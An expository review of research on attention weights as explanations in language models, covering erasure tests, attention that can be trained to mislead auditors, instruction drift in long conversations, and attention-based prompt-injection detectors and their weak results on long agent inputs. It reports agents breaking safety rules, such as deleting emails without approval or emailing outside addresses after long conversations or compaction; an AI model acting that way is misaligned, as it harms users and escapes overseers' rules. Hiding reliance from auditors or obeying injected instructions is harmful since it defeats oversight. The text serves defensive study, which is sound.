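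The adversarial model in the last row came from the fourth test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole model to match the original's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's, rather than altering attention weights one text at a time. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.906, about the same as the original, with an average divergence of 0.41 out of a possible 0.69 (in natural-log units, equivalent to 1 bit). But pushing the attention further away reduced accuracy more than the text-by-text search had suggested.

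Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain what a model does depends on what the explanation is for. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one describes what the model actually did. Attention weights can often provide a plausible explanation that isn't faithful. Someone checking whether a safety-relevant circuit has changed needs a faithful explanation, and the two papers agree more about whether attention provides one than their titles suggest.

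### Erasing the most-attended positions

A more direct way to test whether attention affects the output is to remove some of it. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Some of the classifiers attended to words and others to whole sentences, and each had five or ten possible classes.

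Larger weights tended to matter more. Erasing the most-attended sentence usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, and when it didn't, the two sentences usually had similar weights. But the effects were small. Across four datasets, neither erasure changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of texts, even though most of these models had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. One possible reason is that a text about sport may mention it in several sentences, any one of which would be enough for the model to classify the text.

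Serrano and Smith then ranked positions by attention weight or by gradient and erased them one at a time, from the highest-ranked down, until the class changed. In every model whose encoder mixed context into the word vectors, erasing by gradient changed the class in fewer steps at least 1.6 times as often as erasing by attention weight did. In many texts, erasing the few words that stood out on an attention map was not enough to change the class, and they also had to erase many positions with small weights.

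### Positions that hold other words

These results depended heavily on the encoder. Changing a decision took the most erasures with recurrent encoders, which let every hidden state draw on the whole text. It took fewer with encoders that used only neighbouring words, and fewer still with no encoder, when each position held just its own word. Without an encoder, attention also ranked importance about as well as the gradient or better. Jain and Wallace saw the same pattern on film reviews, where τ between attention and the gradient rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 when they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that treats each word separately.

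*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) supports this explanation with LSTMs trained to keep their hidden states different from one another. Shuffling the attention weights changed these models' outputs significantly, while an ordinary LSTM's outputs stayed similar. Much of the 2019 evidence against attention as an explanation may therefore come from hidden states that had lost information about their own words, or had become similar to each other, before they reached the attention layer.

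Transformers also mix information between tokens. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much the original token contributed to each position in BERT. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the original one at about 30% of positions. A simple linear map could still recover the original token from the last layer 93% of the time, so a token can be recoverable from its position even when most of the content there comes from other tokens.

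In a generative model, unlike in BERT, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the rule "never give advice on medicine doses", the position of "never" therefore can't contain anything about doses, but the full stop can hold a summary of the whole rule. A head that puts its weight on that full stop may be using it as an attention sink or retrieving information about the rule, and the weight alone can't distinguish the two.

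In the Aunt Sally example, Kamath and colleagues traced this kind of mixing in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Early heads attend from "Sally" to the word before it and add the information that this word was a title to the "Sally" position. Later heads use the information accumulated at that position to find the right name. An attention map of the later heads would show only a link to "Sally", although some of the information they use came from "Aunt".

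### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head can produce the same output vector from quite different attention weights. Suppose the vectors a head would copy from three tokens all point in the same direction and have lengths 1, 2 and 3. Putting all the weight on the second token gives an output of length 2, and so does putting half on the first and half on the third.

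In general, changes $\delta_j$ to the weights leave the output as it was if

$$\sum_j\delta_j=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_j\delta_j\,W_OW_Vx_j=0.$$

The copied vectors lie in a space of at most $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions. If a text has more than $d_{\text{head}}+1$ tokens, some nonzero set of changes to the weights satisfies both equations, and scaling it down keeps every weight positive. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so a 128-token text allows at least 63 independent ways to change the weights at one position without affecting the head's output there.

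Brunner and colleagues subtracted the part of the attention that has no effect on the output and called the remainder effective attention. It matched the raw weights for texts of up to 64 tokens but differed from them for longer texts. In BERT's middle layers, effective attention lacked the large peak that the raw weights had on the separator token. Effective attention can be negative, so its values can't be read as proportions.

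Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in Brunner and colleagues' proof. A head computes its whole table of weights from queries and keys of limited size, so it can't generate some of the alternatives that Brunner and colleagues allowed. The weights are therefore closer to unique than the proof implied, though Bhardwaj and colleagues still considered them liable to be non-unique.

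Recorded attention weights are the ones the model computed, but comparing them between checkpoints can mislead. The weights can differ between two checkpoints without changing the head's output, and a divergence between the two sets of weights would still register the difference. Comparing the vectors that the head writes avoids this problem.

### Models trained to give misleading attention

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while appearing to ignore them. They added a penalty to the ordinary training objective,

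$$R=-\lambda\log(1-m_S),$$

where $m_S$ is the span mass on the forbidden words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In one task the model had to label a short biography as being about a man or a woman, and the forbidden words were the pronouns that determined the label. The table gives the results for the stronger penalty, along with the accuracy of models trained on text without the pronouns.

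| Model | Weight on pronouns, normal training | Weight with penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Accuracy without pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 99.2% | 0.8% | 99.2% | 66.8% |
| BiLSTM | 96.8% | below 0.000001% | 100% | 63.3% |
| BERT, average over heads | 80.8% | below 0.001% | 99.9% | 72.8% |

All three models still used the pronouns, but in different ways. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention weight on pronouns to zero, the BiLSTM still got more than 99% of cases right, because it had passed the information to neighbouring positions. The accuracy of the model with only word vectors fell to about 50%, because it had been compensating for small weights by making the pronouns' vectors much longer. Value norms would have revealed the longer vectors, but not the information the BiLSTM had passed to neighbouring positions.

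The method didn't always work this well. In a sentiment task, the two simpler models lost a lot of accuracy when the penalty pushed their attention away from the review, while BERT lost almost none. In English-to-German translation, the stronger penalty cut the weight on the matching source words from 20.6% to 1.1%, but the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from 24.4 to 20.6.

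Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students attention maps from models that used gender to tell physicians from surgeons. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original attention, and none when they saw the manipulated attention. Three people are too few for a reliable estimate of how often such maps mislead, but the models' accuracy figures don't depend on the students' judgments.

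These experiments show how a developer could mislead an auditor who looks only at attention. They don't show that ordinary fine-tuning hides a model's reliance in this way, because the training objective here directly rewarded hiding it. The results also mean that a drop in span mass between checkpoints doesn't prove that the later model has stopped using the system prompt.

### Input saliency and the remaining uses of attention

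Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the dispute had overlooked an easier option. The goal in most of the papers was to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and input saliency methods are designed for this. A saliency score tracks an input word's effect through the whole computation to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step, at positions that may already mix information from several words.

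A common version multiplies the gradient by the input:

$$s_i=\nabla_{x_i}f_c\cdot x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for word $i$ before the first layer and $f_c$ is the output of interest. In a study of refusal, $f_c$ could be the score of a token that opens a refusal. The gradient alone measures sensitivity, not contribution. If an output equals $5a+b$, with $a=0.1$ and $b=3$, the output is more sensitive to $a$, but $a$ contributes only 0.5 while $b$ contributes 3.

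Gradients can be close to zero when an output has levelled off, even for an essential word. Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs between a neutral baseline and the real text. Occlusion reruns the model once for each word, with that word removed. Gradient methods need only a forward and a backward pass, so Bastings and Filippova saw little practical reason to prefer attention.

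They didn't claim that saliency was the final answer. Removing a word can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. Some saliency methods have given unreliable results. A list of scores for single words also can't show that "never" and "doses" matter only in combination.

Attention remains useful for other questions. Bastings and Filippova considered the role of attention worth studying in itself, including what particular heads specialise in. How much attention matters also depends on the task. Forcing equal weights barely affected several of Wiegreffe and Pinter's classifiers, but it lowered the BLEU score of Pruthi and colleagues' translation model from 24.4 to 18.5. A weight near zero can also show that a head took almost nothing directly from a position, provided the vector it would copy from there is of ordinary length.

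*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how the field moved from this dispute to intervening on heads. Kadem and Zheng think attention maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers should then test by changing the model. A researcher can reasonably use a map to choose which heads to ablate first.

### Raising attention in generative models

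The classifiers of 2019 read a text and chose a label. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya studied the question in small generative transformers. They suspected that function words, by which they meant articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, help a model carry context forward. If attention to these words is what carries the context, increasing that attention should improve the model's predictions.

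They added a constant of up to 2 to the pre-softmax score of every function word, in all heads and layers. With a constant of 2, the average weight on function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in Llama-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). Each position gained, on average, less than 0.3 percentage points of a head's attention.

| Model | Runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
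| GPT-2 | 10 seeds, 100 samples | No significant gain; best 0.33 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 seeds, 50 samples | From 2.82 points better to 1.53 worse; about zero overall |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 seeds | No significant gain |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 seeds | Up to 5.03 points worse |

OPT improved at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got worse at 40 to 90. Dangal and Shakya treat the evidence of harm to the larger Llama as preliminary because it comes from two seeds.

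The experiment is good evidence against the idea that increasing attention to function words everywhere improves these models, but it is a weak test of anything broader. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the bias may have had little effect at the longer distances where they found no benefit. Averaging over all heads could hide improvements in a few of them. The paper reports the effects as changes in "degradation", which it formally defines only for attention weights, so readers can't easily judge how large the effects on predictions were. All the models were base models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, reading no more than 512 tokens, and none of the tests involved safety.

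In a separate experiment in the same paper, Dangal and Shakya measured how average attention declines with distance. By 80 tokens it had fallen by 82% to 92% from its level at five tokens, but at exactly 100 tokens it rose to 2.6 times the five-token level in OPT and 3.7 times in Llama-3.2-1B. Because of how they sampled positions, the position 100 tokens back could be the very start of the text, where the attention sink is. They left that distance out of their analysis. The anomaly doesn't affect the bias test, but it shows how easily a sink can be mistaken for a long-range connection.

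Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models could retrieve one of four invented facts, with 200 trials at each distance. As the distance increased from 10 to 80 tokens, OPT's success rate rose from 36% to 84% and Llama-3.2-1B's from 35.5% to 58.5%, while average attention fell. That counts against a simple link between average attention and retrieval, although the longer distances also spaced the facts further apart. The gap between the two models supports a link, because OPT's attention declined less steeply than Llama's and OPT retrieved more, but Dangal and Shakya cite it as further evidence against one.

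### Why a head attends where it does

Even a faithful attention map would leave out why a head attends to a particular position. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues called this the main remaining problem in understanding attention in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic. They also found that a single head is often the wrong unit to study. They tried to describe how information moves in an 18-layer model using features, which are directions in activation space that often have a recognisable meaning. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. A single act of attention may therefore be spread across several heads, each showing only part of it.

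Kamath and colleagues' method breaks the pre-softmax score down into contributions from pairs of features. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a small number of features, on the residual stream at each layer. If feature $a$ has direction $f_a$ and strength $u_a(i)$ at position $i$, the score before scaling is approximately

$$(W_Qx_i)^\top(W_Kx_j)\approx\sum_a\sum_b u_a(i)\,u_b(j)\;f_a^\top W_Q^\top W_Kf_b,$$

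plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. Each term belongs to one pair of features, with one at the position that is reading and the other at the position it may read from. If their strengths are 2 and 3 and the head's matrices give the pair a value of 0.5, that pair adds 3 to the score. Sorting the terms by size gives a list of reasons for attending.

They then work out which heads matter for a given link between features. A head's contribution is the product of its attention weight, how strongly its output-value circuit turns the earlier feature into the later one, and the strengths of both features.

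In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The important attention heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of that option. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature there and added it to another option, the model's answer changed. An attention map would have shown that the heads attended to option B, but not that the model had already marked it as correct.

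Another example shows that averaging over heads can mislead, because the same attention weight on the same word can support opposite answers depending on the head. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both prompts, heads attended from the colour to "banana", but one group did so when the colour matched the fruit and another when it didn't. Replacing the "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads reduced attention in the first group, increased it in the second and changed the answer to "No".

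In the Aunt Sally intervention, Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3% to 10% of all heads to stop the model from supplying "Sally". When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head attends to it instead. Attention recorded during a normal run would not show such replacements.

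The method explains scores better than it explains weights. Softmax normalises scores across positions, so a token can gain weight just because another token's score fell, and finding such cases still takes manual inspection. Many models also encode word order by rotating queries and keys, which affects the scores without appearing in the residual stream. In the multiple-choice example, the part the features failed to reconstruct hid how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Kamath and colleagues present a handful of worked examples, none about refusal or obedience to a system prompt.

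## Attention to instructions over a long conversation

Chatbots often follow their system prompt less closely as a conversation gets longer, even though the prompt is still in the text they process. A common explanation is that the prompt receives less attention. Researchers have shown that chatbots can become less likely to follow instructions in long conversations and that attention to the early text falls too, but it is much harder to show that the drop in attention causes the change in behavior.

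### How researchers measured instruction drift

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 system prompts, each with a test question and a short program that scores the answer from 0 to 1. For the prompt "Always reply in French", the program estimates the probability that the answer is in French. Two copies of a model with different system prompts then talked to each other for eight rounds. To test whether a copy still followed its system prompt in a given round, the researchers replaced the incoming message with the test question and scored the new reply.

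In 200 conversations with a copy of itself, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow the copy's. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score for following its prompt still dropped by 10%. Li and colleagues call this instruction drift.

Li and colleagues then tracked the span mass on the system prompt in one head of LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. It stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. They say only that attention decay and instruction drift occur together. The evidence for this is limited, because the attention weights come from a single head in a model a tenth the size of the one whose behaviour they measured.

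They explain the pattern geometrically. In a simplified transformer without MLPs, they proved that the model's new tokens stay within roughly the same narrow cone of directions as the system prompt, while a user's tokens can widen it. This fits the plateaus and the drops, but they proved it only for the directions of the token vectors and didn't calculate the attention weights.

### What dilution alone predicts

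Under uniform attention, the shop assistant's 100-token system prompt would hold 10% of the weight at 1,000 tokens and 1% at 10,000. Real heads have preferences. Suppose an instruction $S$ takes up $|S|$ of a text's $n$ tokens, and a head scores each of them higher than the other tokens by $b$ before the softmax. The span mass on the instruction is then

$$m_S=\frac{|S|\,e^{b}}{|S|\,e^{b}+n-|S|}.$$

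The instruction would need a score advantage of about 2.4 ($e^b=11$) to keep 10% of the weight at 10,000 tokens. If a head's score advantage for the instruction stays the same, the instruction's weight will therefore fall as the text grows.

This loss is real, since the head copies less from the instruction. But it happens whether or not the model obeys, so a fall in span mass means little without a baseline for the same conversation length. A simple baseline is the share the prompt would get if attention were spread evenly over all tokens. Suppose the span mass on a 100-token prompt falls from 5% at 1,000 tokens to 2% at 10,000. The uniform share falls from 10% to 1%, so the prompt goes from half its uniform share to twice that share. Attention sinks distort this ratio, so it is better to compare conversations of equal length in which the model obeys with ones in which it disobeys.

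Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rhea*, attribute lost instructions partly to attention dilution and describe standard attention as giving every token equal weight. That is only true of a uniform head, and the head that Li and colleagues tracked was not uniform. Under uniform attention, the prompt's share of attention would fall from 10% to 8% over a 250-token reply that began at 1,000 tokens, but the measured share barely changed during a reply.

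### Split-softmax

If lost attention causes drift, restoring it should help. Li and colleagues' remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's total weight $\pi$ to the power $k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to make room:

$$A'_{ij}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,A_{ij} & \text{if } j \text{ is in the system prompt}\\[2ex]\dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,A_{ij} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

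With $k=0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the share for the rest of the text drops from 96% to 80%. Tokens within each part keep their relative weights. The method changes every head in every layer and needs no retraining.

Split-softmax made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its system prompt more closely, but stronger settings lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax matched or beat the alternatives, which included repeating the system prompt before user messages. Split-softmax worked better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later on.

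This is limited evidence for attention decay, because extra attention to an instruction could improve obedience even if the drift had another cause, such as the model imitating its conversation partner. The method was also least competitive in the later rounds, where attention decay should matter most.

### How long a prompt leaves a trace

Attention weights show how much a head reads from a prompt, but not how much of the prompt's effect remains in the activations. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured that effect by giving a model two different prompts followed by the same human-written text. If the model had written its own continuations, the two texts would have differed, and so would the activations, even if nothing else remained of the prompts. With a shared continuation $c$, any difference must come from the prompts $x$ and $x'$:

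$$\Delta_\ell(t)=h_\ell(x'\circ c,\,t)-h_\ell(x\circ c,\,t).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $t$ counts tokens from the end of the prompt, and $\circ$ joins the two texts. Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset. Its size falls roughly as a power law, $t^{-\alpha}$. When $t$ grows tenfold, the offset shrinks to a tenth of its size if $\alpha=1$ and to about a quarter if $\alpha=0.6$.

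Xiang ran the test on Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and texts of up to about 2,000 tokens. Beyond the first layers, the exponent was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones with random weights. Training therefore makes the prompt's effect fade faster. The degree of difference between the prompts affects the size of the offset but hardly affects how fast it fades. In a late layer of the trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.69 for prompts that differed by one word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences.

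The paper also proves that, for a prompt of $P$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers, the offset is at most a constant times

$$\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}.$$

The proof requires softmax attention over the whole text and activations that stay clear of zero before normalisation. It implies that the prompt's effect on the next token, given the text so far, eventually vanishes. But the constant in the bound is enormous in trained models. In the early layers of Pythia-160m, the bound only becomes informative once the text is more than ten million times as long as the prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the measured exponents. The proof also excludes linear and sliding-window attention, which many current models use.

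The model may still be able to find an instruction after its offset has faded. The shop assistant's rule about doses could leave almost no trace while a customer asks about delivery, yet a later question about doses could still make a head attend to it. Xiang's continuations were encyclopaedia passages unrelated to the prompts, and an average over such text would not show this.

Models can recall instructions that they fail to follow. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), GPT-4o reproduced earlier instructions exactly in 61% of cases and closely in most others, so forgetting could not explain most of its failures to follow them. In one privacy task, an attention map showed the model attending mainly to the latest request and too little to the instruction to keep information secret. A single map is only an illustration, but it suggests that attention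 when the model answers may matter more than average attention over the conversation.

### Direct and relayed influence

A prompt can influence a later position directly, when a head there attends to the prompt, or by relay, when the head attends to a token after the prompt that has already absorbed information from it. For example, if the shop assistant attends to its rule while processing the word "medicine" in a customer's message, later heads can pick up the rule from that word. Span mass on the system prompt measures only direct attention.

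Xiang split each attention head's output into the part read directly from the prompt and the part relayed through the continuation. In the untrained Pythia-160m, relay made up 73% to 97% of the late offset beyond the first layer, and it barely faded. Relayed information began to fade between training steps 128 and 512, before attention sinks had formed, so sinks can't have started the fading.

In the fully trained model, the direct and relayed parts of the prompt's trace point in partly opposite directions late in the text. In the deeper layers, the direct part fades with an exponent of about 0.4 and the relayed part with an exponent of about 0.2, but their sum fades with an exponent of about 0.6. The sum fades faster because the two parts increasingly cancel, so neither part alone shows how long the prompt's influence lasts.

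Xiang calls attention weights a misleading proxy because attention to the prompt predicted the measured exponent only around training steps 512 to 1,000. Before then, attention to the prompt didn't capture the relayed information. Later, much of the weight went to attention sinks inside the prompt, which carried no information about its content. Weighting attention by the value vectors didn't solve the problem.

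Prompt attention also did badly as a warning signal in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026). The study used low attention to the prompt to detect severely repetitive output from OPT-2.7B and got an AUROC of 0.31, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means the repetitive outputs usually had more attention on the prompt than other outputs. Marwah and colleagues still gave attention the largest weight in their combined warning score because they considered it the signal closest to instruction following. They validated the score against repetition, not broken instructions.

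### Adding attention back

To test whether dilution causes the forgetting, Xiang added a bias to the pre-softmax score of the prompt tokens:

$$s\,\ln\frac{n}{P}.$$

The bias grows as the text gets longer, and $s$ sets its strength. At full strength ($s=1$), it adds more attention to the prompt than is needed to restore a small lost share. In a head that otherwise attends uniformly, a 100-token prompt would hold 53% of the attention weight at 1,000 tokens and 50% at 10,000. As a placebo, Xiang applied the same bias to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt.

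The table shows the exponent in a late layer of the trained Pythia-160m. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so an increase means its predictions got worse.

| Strength $s$ | Exponent, bias on prompt | Perplexity | Exponent, placebo | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

The bias on the prompt slowed forgetting far more than the placebo did, which is good evidence that attention to the prompt helps maintain its trace. In the untrained model, where attention is nearly uniform, the full bias cut the exponent from 0.35 to 0.06, so dilution explains almost all the forgetting there. In the trained model, stopping the decay completely required a separate setting for each head. This raised perplexity by at least 140%, so the model may no longer work in the same way.

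The bias also made the models more likely to follow the system prompt "answer only in French". At half strength, it raised Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's share of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version started at 84% and reached 94% to 100%. But with the larger model, a constant bias of the same average strength worked just as well. This suggests that growing dilution wasn't the specific problem, because a correction that grows with the text should then have worked better.

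As a side effect, the share of the larger model's outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. In more natural eight-turn conversations, the share that stayed in French throughout rose from 78% to 84% or 91%, depending on the strength. With only 32 conversations per setting, these gains could be due to chance.

### Instructions that survive in the text

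An instruction to write in French is unusually easy for a model to keep following, because each French sentence it writes makes another more likely. Xiang let models continue freely from different prompts and trained a classifier to tell the prompts apart from a short window of the generated text. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre, but it could still identify the prompt's language with an accuracy of 0.81 for Qwen and 0.84 for Pythia, where chance is 0.5. When both prompts were followed by the same text, the trace of their language faded about as fast as that of a single changed word, so it was the generated text that had preserved the language.

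A model can keep following an instruction while attention to the original wording falls, because its earlier replies can serve as examples. This may help less with prohibitions. If a model acting as a shop assistant is told not to discuss doses, the chat contains no example of it refusing until someone asks about them.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared requirements with prohibitions. Models acting as debugging agents read eight formatting rules from a policy file at turn 2. Mistral Large 3 included a required incident number in every final report, however long the session, but its compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25. Its earlier output gave it examples to copy, including both the incident numbers and any stray bullet points.

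Gamage acknowledges that such examples may help models keep following requirements, but concludes that attention dilution is the main reason they stop following prohibitions. The study didn't measure attention, and one of its controls counts against that conclusion. Adding descriptions of 20 cloud tools to the context increased rule-breaking in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Neutral descriptions of similar length produced only 38% of that increase in Gemini and none in Llama, so content mattered more than length.

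The contrast between requirements and prohibitions is also less general than the title suggests. At turn 25, Mistral still obeyed a ban on the word "however" in every report and a ban on the first person in 97% of them. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke any rule. Bullet points may have been especially hard to suppress because the final request was for a detailed incident report.

### Evidence on safety constraints

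Formatting rules are easy to test, but breaking them does little harm. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested rules that protect against damage, such as getting the user's approval before deleting an email. In each of 103 scenarios, an agent received a task and a safety rule, had an unrelated, harmless conversation, and was then asked to resume the task. The long conversations had about 6,000 tokens, well within the context limits of current models.

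GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs when a long conversation separated the rule from the request, compared with 1.0% when the conversation was short or the request repeated the rule. All seven models tested were less safe after a long conversation when the request didn't repeat the rule. The unsafe completion rate for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, rose from 2.5% to 31.1%.

For GPT-5.5, a long conversation did no harm when the rule was repeated at the end, so length alone was not the problem. This result is consistent with the model attending too little to a distant rule. But repeating the rule also makes clear that it applies to the new request, so the model may instead process the old rule but fail to connect it with the resumed task. These behavioural results can't separate the two explanations.

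Restating rules is an effective way to reduce violations. Shen and colleagues built a system that stores safety rules and inserts the relevant ones into later requests. This alone cut Qwen3.5-4B's unsafe completions from 31.1% to 4.3%. Adding an automatic check before each action lowered the rate to 1.9%, and the two together eliminated unsafe completions in GPT-5.5's runs. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B gradually began to exceed a word limit, then returned to it as soon as a reminder restated the rules.

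Reminders don't always work so well. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD for 28 turns. Repeating the whole description of the student from time to time reduced drift by 35% to 38%, while instructions that named the specific behaviour to correct reduced it by 87%. Each intervention affected only the next reply, so some drift was likely to remain. The gap suggests that repeating the original instruction nearer to the reply is only part of the solution. However, the specific instructions had an advantage because they came from a monitor that saw ratings on the same scale the researchers used to measure drift.

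Some safety behaviour depends much less on the system prompt because training has built it into the model. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), adding padding to the context changed many agents' refusal rates in unexpected ways, but GPT-5's very high rate did not fall. Attention to the system prompt may reveal little about such refusals. The shop assistant's ban on dosage advice is different because it comes only from the prompt.

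*Governance Decay* (2026) found a similar divide when agent software shortened the conversation history to save space, a process called compaction. Violations of a company rule against emailing outside addresses rose by 62 percentage points across seven models. The increases were concentrated in company-specific rules like this one, while safety norms that the models already followed without instructions were largely unaffected. Compaction can remove a rule from the text, so anyone measuring attention to an instruction in a long-running agent should first check that the instruction is still there.

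## Attention diverted by injected instructions and hidden triggers

An attacker can also weaken a system prompt's influence by writing text to compete with it. Suppose the shop asks its assistant to summarise customer reviews, and one review contains a prompt injection, in this case an instruction to recommend a rival shop. The model receives the shop's instruction and the review as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in its architecture stops it from treating the review as a command. Researchers call an injection indirect when it arrives through a document, web page or software tool instead of from the user. These attacks are most dangerous against agents, which can obey an injection by sending an email or deleting a file.

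An attacker who can influence a model's training can instead build in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Injections and triggers both produce detectable patterns in attention weights, but the patterns are quite different.

### How Attention Tracker works

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko et al., 2024) compared attention from the last prompt token in Llama-3-8B on ordinary inputs and on inputs with an injected instruction. On ordinary inputs, certain heads put much of their weight on the trusted instruction. On inputs with an injection, those heads shifted weight from the trusted instruction to the injected one. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect.

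To find the heads that show it, they devised the selection rule that Gupta and Tembey later used. The model reads 30 sentences that GPT-4 wrote, with and without a simple injected command, after a trivial instruction to say a certain word. A head qualifies if its span mass on the instruction falls far enough under attack:

$$\mu_{\text{normal}}-\mu_{\text{attack}}>k\,(\sigma_{\text{normal}}+\sigma_{\text{attack}}),$$

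where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's span mass over the sentences, and $k$ is 4. Suppose a head's average falls from 0.60 to 0.20 under attack, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The drop of 0.40 exceeds $4\times0.07=0.28$, so the head stays. A head that falls only to 0.45 does not qualify.

To check a new input, Attention Tracker averages the span mass on the trusted instruction $I$ over the set $\mathcal H$ of chosen heads:

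$$\mathrm{FS}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}m_I^{(h)}.$$

The detector flags the input if this focus score falls below a threshold. The published formula uses the span mass itself, but Kawasaki and Lee point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) that the public code first divides it by the combined weight on the instruction and the data. Gupta and Tembey use this ratio.

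Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the focus score reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on one collection of attacks and 0.97 to 0.99 on another. The choice of heads made a large difference. In Llama-3-8B, the rule kept 0.3% of the heads, about three out of 1,024, and gave an AUROC of 0.986 on the second collection, compared with 0.821 when averaging over every head and 0.869 under a stricter rule that kept 0.1%.

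Hung and colleagues also found that more successful types of attack drew more attention away from the original instruction. But they compared only a few types, which also differ in wording and length, so this is weak evidence that the shift in attention causes a model to follow the injected instruction.

### Attention in agents' longer inputs

Hung and colleagues describe their method as training-free. In October 2026, Kawasaki and Lee objected that the 30 sentences, with and without the injected command, are training data because they determine which heads the detector uses. The selection rule also keeps only heads whose attention shifts away from the instruction under attack. A head whose share of attention on the instruction reliably rose from 0.30 to 0.70 would be just as informative as one whose share fell, but the rule would discard it.

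In research sponsored by the security company HiddenLayer, Kawasaki and Lee tested the detector on the same five models, with heads chosen using the synthetic sentences. They confirmed the original result on short, single-turn attacks, with an average AUROC of 0.97. The average was 0.89 on attacks against an email assistant and 0.72 on InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The average was only 0.57, barely better than chance, on AgentDojo, where attacks are embedded in long tool outputs such as banking records. In Llama-3-8B, the focus scores of harmless and attacked AgentDojo inputs largely overlapped. Choosing new heads using AgentDojo examples raised the average only to 0.62.

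Their alternative, AttnDA, uses every head and gives head $h$ a weight of roughly

$$w_h=\frac{\mu_{\text{attack}}-\mu_{\text{normal}}}{s^2_{\text{attack}}+s^2_{\text{normal}}},$$

where the means and the variances $s^2$ are those of the head's attention share on the instruction. A head whose share falls under attack gets a negative weight, one whose share rises gets a positive weight, and a head that varies a lot for other reasons gets a weight near zero. After training on AgentDojo examples, AttnDA reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on new ones. After training on the synthetic sentences it reached only 0.62, and no other benchmark took it above 0.65. Using both directions therefore helped greatly when the training data came from the right kind of task, but only slightly when it didn't.

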